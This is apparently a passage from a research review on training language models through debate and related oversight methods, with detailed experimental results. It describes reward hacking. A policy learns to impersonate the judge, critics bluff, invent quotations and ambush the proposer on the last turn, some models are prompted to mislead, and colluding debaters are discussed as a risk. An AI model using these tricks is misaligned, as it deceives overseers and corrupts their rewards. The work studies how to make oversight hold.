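| "Yes", if one critique in ten quotes clause 31 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Without critiques, the judge selects the wrong answer. If half the critiques quote the clause, the average critique is enough to correct the judge's choice, and a stronger critic changes only the scores. Selecting the strongest critique matters only when most critiques miss the flaw.

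### What the selection experiment found

The main experiment used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. Other runs used GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12b as judges.

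Without a critic, stronger selection always raises the proposer's win rate, because it selects for the judge's score. Accuracy also rose on the puzzles, by about 20 percentage points, but it fell on the programming problems, so the judge was approving wrong programs more often. The table shows how further rounds changed the results.

| Task | Adding a critic | Then adding a rebuttal | Debate compared with giving the proposer more thinking |
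|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Accuracy up, win rate down | Accuracy up | Debate better |
| Grid puzzles | Accuracy up | Accuracy up | Debate better |
| Lean proofs | Accuracy up, win rate down | Accuracy down, win rate up | More thinking better |

The last column comes from a control in which the proposer could use as many extra thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. It shows that the gains on programs and puzzles did not come only from generating more text. On the Lean proofs, rebuttals seem to have helped the proposer persuade the judge without helping the judge recognise valid proofs. The general pattern also held for 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved only some of the time.

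Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference to the judge's verdicts, but here they changed proposer accuracy in all three domains. Both results can be true, because selection depends on the highest-scoring solutions, and a rebuttal that reorders a few of them can change accuracy even if it rarely changes the verdict on a typical answer. With so few questions, the difference could also come from the particular tasks and models.

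Neither selecting stronger critiques nor selecting better rebuttals had a detectable effect on proposer accuracy overall. This is the most surprising result, because the theory of debate relies on both sides arguing well. However, Arcadia Alignment does not treat the question as settled, and the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Stronger selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques, so the estimates get noisier as the effect should be growing.

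Results varied more across individual programming problems. On five of the ten, a stronger critic helped, usually because it found an input on which the program failed. On another, even the strongest critics could not find such an input, and selecting among them made things worse.

One of the published examples also shows that selection can favour a critique for the wrong reason. The program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique covered several small cases without finding a mismatch, and the judge gave the program a score of 0.59. A stronger critique used a star with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and put the true value at 4. The judge's score fell to zero, which was the right verdict because the formula is wrong for this case. But the critique was wrong too. The walk takes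 one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other, so the true value is 5.

A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post helps explain the weak effect of stronger critics. Averaging the judge's scores over additional critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique helped little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The main results already averaged over 50 critiques per solution, even for the "unoptimised" critic. A developer who used only one critique per answer would get a much noisier reward, though training would average out some of the noise over many updates.

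### How far selection can stand in for training

Arcadia Alignment gives two reasons to think that best-of-N applies enough optimisation pressure to be informative. The proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 points, far more than one training update would achieve, and in some settings accuracy fell while the win rate rose, as happens in reward hacking. Anthropic's 2023 runs offer some further support, since training and best-of-N each raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and the gains added up when the researchers combined the two methods.

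But selection can only choose from what the model already writes. Suppose the proposer uses a trick that fools the judge in one solution out of 1,000. About 95% of pools of 50 solutions will not contain the trick. Best-of-*n* can multiply the frequency of any behaviour by at most *n*, so with *n* = 10 the trick would appear in at most 1% of selected solutions. Training does not have this limit, and in the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, a policy trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge in nearly all its answers.

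Best-of-N also treats every question separately, so a stock phrase that wins on one question is no more likely to appear on the next. Training changes the weights that produce answers to all questions, which lets an exploit spread from one question to others. The phrase that Anthropic's debater learned is the kind of exploit that can spread like this. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot show such behaviour and plans to compare its results with full training runs.

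The same limits can make debate look worse than it is. If a critic almost never finds a failing input, there are almost no good critiques to select, but the critic might learn to find one through training. To save money, the experimenters also turned off the debaters' private reasoning. As a result, critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Training a critic might therefore still help, even though selecting better critiques did not. In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic.

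For this reason, Arcadia Alignment's claim that success under selection is necessary for success in training seems too strong. A protocol could fail with today's prompted critics but work once critics are trained for it. Failures found by selection are more useful as warnings. If choosing among 50 ordinary solutions already lowers accuracy, a developer has good reason to expect problems from training on the same judge's scores, which would apply far more optimisation pressure.

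## Two experiments that trained a policy through debate

In 2026 two teams each trained a model on a judge's verdicts, rather than only selecting among the model's answers. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used an open model and competition mathematics. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose training study appeared in August, used harder problems and more capable models. In both experiments the proposer chooses its own answer, and the judge's verdict on that answer is used directly as the reward, without a reward model. Both studies use the answer key only for marking, except in one reference condition each.

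In both experiments, the policy outcome is the proposer's accuracy, because users would see only its first answer. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as the first answers become more accurate. Judge accuracy therefore matters only as an indicator of how training is going, and the two studies suggest that it can be misleading.

### Better answers from a worsening judge

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to play both proposer and critic. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. They compared four ways of rewarding the proposer:

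- Ground-truth reward, which they expected to set the ceiling.
- Consultancy, in which the judge reads only the proposer's solution. They expected this to set the floor. Because the proposer picks its own answer, it is open consultancy used for training.
- A two-turn debate, in which a critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
- A four-turn debate, in which the proposer replies to the critic and the critic then speaks once more.

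Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, and 100 steps cost about $250. Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose under all four rewards. With the Llama judge, accuracy under both debate rewards ended up between accuracy under consultancy and under the ground-truth reward, as the team had hoped. When the judge was a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the accuracies under the four rewards were no longer clearly separated. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

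The judge's accuracy, by contrast, fell sharply after the first 50 steps in the four-turn debate with the Llama judge, mostly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution, whatever its merits. It often agreed with the proposer at first and attacked the solution only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge was also swayed, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

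Before training, the team ran debates and adjusted the prompts until the proposer's reward tracked its accuracy well. The empty critiques became a problem only once the critic had been rewarded for winning.

### Why the proposer keeps learning

Proposer accuracy kept rising even though the judge was likely to reject whatever the proposer wrote. This is possible because, as in the lease example, each reward counts only relative to the average for its question. If the critic makes the judge harsher towards all eight answers, that average falls too, so the update still favours correct answers as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones.

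The figures below are invented, for a question on which six of the eight answers are correct.

| | Before the critic turns harsh | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 82.5% | 38.8% |
| Average push on a correct answer | +0.125 | +0.0375 |
| Average push on a wrong answer | −0.375 | −0.1125 |

After the change, the judge is less accurate than a coin toss, but the pushes keep their direction and 30% of their strength. The judge now rejects all eight answers to a question about 24% of the time, and the proposer learns nothing from those questions. If the critic won every debate, learning would stop. Judge accuracy can't distinguish weakened learning from no learning, because a judge that rejected every answer would still be right about all the wrong ones.

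This explanation fits the results, but the results are preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. The debaters' prompts also encouraged them to seek the truth. The team had not yet tested how much that mattered, or whether an untrained critic would have worked as well. They make no claim about which method is better and describe the results as signs of life.

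They trace the empty critiques to two features of the game. The critic earns reward only by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, and it always has the last word. Possible remedies include penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The team doesn't know whether such changes would make the game robust or whether subtler tricks would replace the old ones.

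### The Google DeepMind set-up

Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on half of a set of problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and kept the other half for validation. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The judge got 66.7% of the validation problems right when it solved them itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

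The baseline is again training with open consultancy. The debate adds a single critique before the judge decides whether the solution's final answer is correct. The same policy model plays proposer and critic under different prompts. Each role can reason before it writes, and neither the other role nor the judge sees this reasoning.

The proposer and the critic split the reward according to the judge's eight votes, so the game is constant-sum. Averaging eight votes also gives the algorithm a more informative reward than a single verdict would, because it distinguishes an answer that wins no votes from one that wins two.

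To train both roles at once, the program picks one turn of the debate at random for each question. It generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each version to the end. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update. Several critiques of the same solution are therefore compared with each other, as are several solutions to the same problem.

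The critic had to keep its visible text within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and this limit turned out to be essential. The critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The proposer's solution had no word limit.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Instead of judge accuracy, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and they treated a fall in it during training as the sign of reward hacking. Let *TP* be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts and *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects. Then

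MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

This is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth, with each coded as 0 or 1. It equals 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge who is always wrong.

An invented example shows why the MCC is useful here. Of 100 solutions, 70 are correct. At first the judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 12 of the wrong ones. After the policy learns to get the judge's approval, the judge accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.92 and judge accuracy drops only from 81% to 74%, but the MCC falls from 0.53 to 0.29.

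The coefficient is closely related to Youden's index. *Mind your prevalence!* writes it in terms of the judge's error rates and the share of positive cases, and that expression can be rearranged as

MCC = *J* · √(*c*(1 − *c*)) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *c* is the share of answers that are correct and *q* the share that the judge accepts. The MCC can thus change as the policy improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5 throughout, but its MCC is 0.49 when 65% of answers are correct, 0.46 at 75% and 0.26 at 95%. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer it to several alternatives, one of which (bookmaker informedness) is the same quantity as *J*. For following a judge through training, *J* has the advantage of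 not moving with the policy's accuracy. Over the range of accuracies in the Google DeepMind experiment the difference is small.

Both measures have a weakness when an experimenter pools verdicts from many questions. Suppose a policy gets 90% of its answers right on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, and the judge accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. With equal numbers of each kind, both *J* and the MCC are 0.8. But all the answers to each question receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. Calculating the measure within each question would better reflect what the policy can learn from.

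### Peak accuracy

The table gives the highest validation accuracy under each reward.

| Reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Ground truth | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

With one more decimal place, the performance gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

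Even the baseline's peak is well above the 66.7% that the judge scores when it solves the problems itself. A judge can therefore train a policy that outperforms it, as expected from the theory of learning from noisy verdicts.

The 45% is much less certain than the accuracies. The upper reference comes from a single run. Lowering it to the bottom of its interval would raise the share recovered to 66%, and raising it by the same amount would lower the share to 34%. The intervals are also too narrow, because Kenton and colleagues treated several answers to the same problem as independent. They give a probability of 99.87% that debate has the higher peak, which they acknowledge is overconfident for the same reason. The experimenters also used validation answers to locate each run's peak, so a run that stays near its best level for longer has more chances to produce a lucky high point. This probably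 favours debate slightly.

The four debate runs differed in word limit or prompt, while the three baseline runs differed only in random seed. The debate runs looked similar, so the result does not seem to depend on one well-chosen setting.

### Sustained accuracy

Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point difference in peaks less important than what happened afterwards. In the baseline, accuracy peaked early and then declined while the reward kept climbing. The judge's MCC fell steadily. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the MCC held up for much longer.

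A developer without an answer key would see only the reward, which looked better in the baseline than in the debate. Such a developer could reach the baseline's peak accuracy of 72.6% only by luck, so comparing peak accuracies understates the practical benefit of debate. If the baseline had fallen to a hypothetical 65% by the time training stopped, and the other two had kept their peak accuracies, debate would have recovered 79% of the gap. Researchers who report the gap recovered should state the point in training at which they measured it, and accuracy at a stopping point fixed in advance is more useful than peak accuracy.

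The proposer trained more slowly under debate than in the baseline, which complicates the comparison. To keep debate stable, the experimenters cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Some of the delay in reward hacking may therefore come from slower training. The three baseline runs all used the higher rate, so they don't show how long accuracy would have lasted at the lower one. Debate's higher peak accuracy is some evidence that it does more than slow training, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak by itself.

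Matches between earlier and later versions of the players also suggest that the plateau is real. Proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved until about 25%. After that, neither side gained consistently on the other, and the experimenters saw no sign of the players cycling through strategies. It remains unexplained why accuracy stopped short of the ground-truth run.

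The transcripts show that the baseline policy learned to write commentary that posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also relied on an authoritative tone and mathematical shortcuts. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks. The critic sometimes pointed to steps the proposer had skipped and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem, which occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority.

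To see how the size of the training set affects reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues also trained policies on a fifth of the problems. With ground-truth reward, the policy did much better on its training problems than on new ones. With a judge's reward, the gap was much smaller. They conclude that learning to convince a judge transfers to new questions more readily than learning to do mathematics. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a policy's behaviour on all the others.

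### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The next test weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, too few to solve most problems itself. The baseline then began exploiting the judge sooner. Debate with one critique did better than the baseline, and letting the proposer answer the critique did better still, in both the judge's MCC and proposer accuracy. With this extra turn, proposer accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the ordinary judge in the one-critique debate.

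In preliminary runs, the extra turn had made no difference with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this judge was already performing well enough that a rebuttal could improve little.

The comparison across judges also shows that the level of the MCC is only loosely connected to policy accuracy. The weakened judge with a rebuttal started at a lower MCC than the ordinary judge with one critique, but the two declined at about the same rate and led to similar policy accuracy. So how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more for the final policy than how good it is at the start, although a lower MCC does slow training. Experiments that score a judge only once, before training, can't measure how fast it deteriorates.

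The arguments were poor. With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, claiming errors that did not exist or quoting text that the proposer had not written. When the proposer could reply, it used emphatic language and made accusations of its own. The judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, and its verdicts improved. Kenton and colleagues call this odd result only a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

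Brown, Kirch and colleagues found the opposite effect of debate length. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to answer every question in the MMLU exam set wrongly, then used debate to train it to answer correctly again. The proposer's accuracy recovered towards the original model's level, but slightly less in longer debates. The figures average over four judges, including a perfect one, so they provide little evidence on whether extra turns help a weak judge in particular. The policy in this experiment only had to stop giving wrong answers to questions it could already answer, whereas the proposer at Google DeepMind had to become better at mathematics.

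An added turn can also give the last word to either side. Kenton and colleagues gave it to the proposer, while the four-turn debate of Wells and colleagues gave it to the critic, which used it to ambush the proposer. Without a comparison that varies only the order, it is hard to separate the effect of the number of turns from the advantage of speaking last.

### Training a model that has orders to mislead

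Another test was whether the reward could overcome instructions to behave badly. The prompt told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it mostly did so, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instructions in its solution. During training it learned to ignore them, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as with normal prompts, both in the baseline and in debate. Accuracy again peaked higher in debate than in the baseline, and the debate judge was again more robust.

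Kenton and colleagues also instructed the critic to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. The critic kept doing this throughout training, which lowered the judge's MCC. Yet the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates with normal prompts, so here too the policy learned well from a judge that was often misled.

The misleading prompt made the baseline slower to exploit the weakened judge, but this is probably not an improvement. The likely reason is that the policy spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions. By then rewards were already high, so the policy had less to gain from tricking the judge.

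Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that misbehaves because a prompt tells it to may stop more easily than one that has learned to misbehave. Brown and colleagues' experiment shows another way the test was mild. Their prompt told both debaters to answer wrongly only on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training set. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health than on the other subjects.

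The debaters were not especially good at hiding what they were doing, and the judges often penalised them for it. Brown and colleagues favour the explanation that improvement on other subjects no longer carried over to health questions, because there the model began by reasoning about its instruction. When they made health questions half of the training set, the two groups recovered at the same rate. When they removed the instruction, training on other subjects alone was almost enough to restore accuracy on health. Training through debate can thus correct bad behaviour that appears everywhere but leave bad behaviour on rare questions largely intact, and the difference would barely show in average accuracy over all questions.

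### What did not work

Kenton and colleagues also report the variants that failed, which is useful because reporting only the successes would make debate training look easier than it is.

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge read two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. It might be harder to fool a judge that can see a correct solution next to a wrong one, but the policy exploited this judge faster than the baseline, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness.
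- **Numbered steps.** The proposer had to break its solution into short steps for easier checking. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.
- **Draws and frozen critics.** Debates that could end in a draw did no better than the baseline, and neither did the debates with a frozen critic mentioned earlier.
- **Unlimited critiques.** Without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long replies. Proposer accuracy collapsed.

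The frozen critic's failure seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment, whose best-of-N experiment found no clear benefit from optimising the critic. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic is adequate at first but becomes less useful as the policy learns what the critic misses. The policy can't learn this under best-of-N selection, which doesn't train it. But the frozen-critic runs were preliminary and used critics from outside the training loop, so they don't establish exactly what training the critic adds.

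Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic's ability was the obstacle. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key to set its reward. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The policy evidently can tell many right solutions from wrong ones, but has trouble convincing this judge. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy to provide a clear training signal, or the judge may be too likely to keep its initial verdict. Either problem would limit how much debate can help, however good the critic becomes.

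This task is also harder than the critic's job in an ordinary debate, because the critic must defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. In the main experiment, the standard prompt also told the critic to confirm a correct solution. The critic often did so early in training but rarely conceded later, because conceding only reduced its reward. A second prompt that told the critic to argue against the solution produced the same behaviour, so the rewards determined how the critic behaved.

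### Why the judge failed in one study and held in the other

Both studies found that, at least with a weak judge, training through debate improved the proposer more than training on the same judge without a critic. Wells and colleagues found that debate training made the judge worse, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that training without a critic made the judge worse and that debate protected against this.

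Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. In their view, Qwen3-30B-A3B had nearly mastered solving the MATH problems and judging solutions before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited each piece of reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the policy artificially weak. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained started with much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

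A simple calculation supports this explanation. If 95% of solutions are correct, an honest critic with a perfect judge can win only 5% of debates, compared with 30% if 70% are correct. Any further reward has to come from convincing the judge that correct solutions are wrong. When the policy has nearly mastered a task, the critic therefore has little to learn except how to mislead the judge. This incentive also exists on harder tasks and grows as the proposer improves, so a debate that begins well balanced may become unbalanced.

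The strength of the judge also matters. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and Wells and colleagues found that a stronger judge resisted being swayed for longer. Results with the weakened Gemini judge were more like those with Llama, in that the critic bluffed freely and the judge was easy to sway. This comparison is the best evidence on the effect of judge strength, because it changes the judge while keeping the policy and the problems the same.

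Even without any training, debate can affect judges differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.068). Each training study used only one or two judge models, so neither shows how well its result would carry over to other judges.

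The third difference is the word limit. A cap of 768 tokens allows roughly 550 words of English, several times as much as the longest critique at Google DeepMind. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, their critic came to dominate the judge, much as Wells and colleagues' critic had. Kenton's team now thinks that debate training by default produces players that exploit the judge, unless something restrains them. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

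None of these three factors explains why the proposer's accuracy collapsed under a dominant critic in one study and kept rising in the other. Perhaps the critic at Google DeepMind won so often that almost no differences in reward remained, while the Llama judge still accepted correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The longer training runs at Google DeepMind may also have given a decline more time to appear. Publishing how often the judge accepted correct and wrong answers to each question would help to settle this.

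Which kind of error the judge makes may matter too. In Wells and colleagues' debates, the judge increasingly rejected correct answers, whereas the judge in the Google DeepMind baseline increasingly accepted wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is the kind of error that did lasting damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, so a fall in judge accuracy or the MCC is more alarming when it comes from false acceptances.

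### From mathematics to tasks without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues see the move beyond mathematics as the most important open question. They could measure the policy on mathematics problems because these have an answer key, but developers want to use debate for tasks such as open-ended research, where there is no answer key and a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models on such tasks and using a more capable model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. The result would depend on how far the two models share blind spots.

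In mathematics, a solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key, so a policy could score well with faulty reasoning. This also made the judge's job harder than it is in debate theory. When a critic exposes a flaw in the reasoning, the final answer might still be right, so the judge has to work out the answer independently to be sure. If the debate were about whether the whole argument is valid, finding the flaw would be enough to settle it.

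The gap in ability between the judge and the policy was also small. The judge could solve two thirds of the problems alone and the trained policy about three quarters, and both models came from the same family. People overseeing a far more capable system would face a larger gap. However, Kenton and colleagues argue that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the experiment is closer to real oversight.

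Kenton and colleagues warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Two copies of a model that already wanted to mislead its overseers could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting debate training while a model is still unlikely to collude. Debate would then have to keep the model from developing a desire to mislead, and could not be relied on to correct a model that already had one.

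## Training experiments with other oversight methods

Researchers have trained models using several oversight methods, including debate. An early example involved no judge and dates from 2018, the year Irving and colleagues proposed debate.

### Building answers from smaller ones

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, several copies of the model in training answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful on harder questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program in place of the person.

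One task is to work out where an element ends up after, say, 20 applications of a rule that rearranges up to 64 elements. The program has one copy of the model work out the first ten applications, and another copy work out the next ten from that result. The copies answer at random at first, so the model can learn only the questions that the program can answer by looking up the rule directly. Once the model has learned two applications, it can learn four, and so on up to 63.

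A second model learned to imitate the program, so the experimenters had to consult the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Training on correct answers for the same tasks took tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved all five tasks with at most a modest increase in training steps and about twice the computation per question.

Christiano and colleagues scored the accuracy of the model answering alone, which is a policy outcome. But the program made no mistakes of its own, so the model had no overseer errors to exploit. Errors came instead from the copies of the model, and these can accumulate. If a model is right 99% of the time about two applications and its errors are independent, chaining 16 of its answers to cover 32 applications gives 85% accuracy. They saw a slight loss at each level. They suspected that many important uses of the method would involve learning a reward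 function from the combined answers instead of training the model to imitate them.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books, with people as the overseers. A program split each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, judging each only against the text the model had been given. A reward model trained on these comparisons guided reinforcement learning. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and the researchers estimated that each data point would cost over 50 times as much to collect from someone who had read the whole book.

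For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

Ratings of whole-book summaries were well below those for any of the smaller tasks. An overseer who sees only a passage cannot notice a mistake that depends on the rest of the chapter. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. More feedback on the higher levels did not solve the problem. Models trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as models trained at every level, and the last model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

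In the largest model, reinforcement learning worked better than imitating human-written summaries, but the model trained with reinforcement learning had also received more data. In a fairer test, which used a smaller model and single passages, training on 10,000 human-written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons between summaries worked better than training on 20,000 human-written summaries alone. People also made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries.

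Wu and colleagues also checked the content of the summaries without human judgments, by having a separate model use them to answer questions about each story. This model scored 21.6 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 32.0 for the best earlier system, which worked from the full text. The weakness of the question-answering model probably explains much of this difference. The study did not train a policy on the judgments of people who had read the whole books, so it has no upper reference for calculating the performance gap recovered.

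### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Another approach is to leave the overseer's mistakes in place and measure how much a stronger model can learn despite them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student outperforms its supervisor. This can happen because the student has already learned a lot about the task in pretraining, so the labels only need to bring that knowledge out.

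Their measure is the performance gap recovered, with the supervisor's accuracy as the baseline and a student trained on correct answers as the upper reference. The results varied by task:

- On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.
- On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.
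- When the student was a reward model for ChatGPT, it usually recovered only about 10%.

One method adds a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No technique worked on every task.

When students were much larger than their supervisors, they often improved at first and then got worse as they began to copy the supervisors' errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy against the answer key peaked would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a policy without a critic, but the cause is different. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's labels are fixed in advance, so the student cannot search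 for answers that fool the supervisor. These experiments therefore show how a model learns from a judge's errors, but provide little evidence about how a policy would exploit them. Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, so they never used their reward models to train a policy.

Shares of a performance gap recovered are comparable only if they are measured from the same baseline. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate recovered 45% of the gap, measured from a policy trained without debate. If the baseline were the judge's own accuracy, as in Burns and colleagues' definition, debate would recover 76% and training without debate would recover 56%.

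In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a student model on labels made with the help of debate. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for three turns over whether a proposed answer was correct. The supervisors were four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B, each trained on correct answers and its own set of debate transcripts. Their averaged predictions on new questions became the labels for a Qwen-14B student. An earlier paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), describes a simpler version in which a weak model reads both sides' final arguments and labels the answer.

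The table gives test accuracy in per cent on science questions (SciQ), two reading tasks (BoolQ and CosmosQA) and human preferences (AnthropicHH). The last row is calculated from the others and uses the student trained without debate as its baseline.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, no debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
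| Student, assigned consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Student, one supervisor with debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student, four supervisors with debate | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Student trained on correct answers | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |
| Gap recovered, as reported | 76.5 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| Gap recovered beyond training without debate | 58 | 37 | 38 | 54 |

The 70% recovery in the AnthropicHH column is meaningless because it is a share of a two-point gap around chance. Half of the answers in each task are correct, so guessing scores 50%, and even the student trained on correct answers barely beats that. On the other tasks, the whole gap is two to four points, so a change of 0.1 points in accuracy moves the reported share by about three or four percentage points.

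Most of the gain came from using four supervisors. With only one, debate added at most 0.2 points. Four supervisors that shared the same debates did little better than one, so the variety of arguments seems to help. But none of the reported comparisons uses four supervisors without debate, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from averaging alone. Lang and colleagues also report the student's accuracy but not the accuracy of the debate-assisted labels, so their results don't show how much the student gained from better labels.

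Making labels more accurate by simply discarding the wrong ones can worsen the set of questions that remains and leave the student weak on hard questions, according to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025). The paper's two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and on two mathematics benchmarks it recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models.

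### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model can check. The large model is the prover and the small one the verifier. They worked on grade-school mathematics problems in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from the answer key to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
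2. The prover receives one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do so.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original weights.

Ideally, the helpful prover is always right, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions and rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. The verifier would then have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, with false positives counted on solutions written to fool it.

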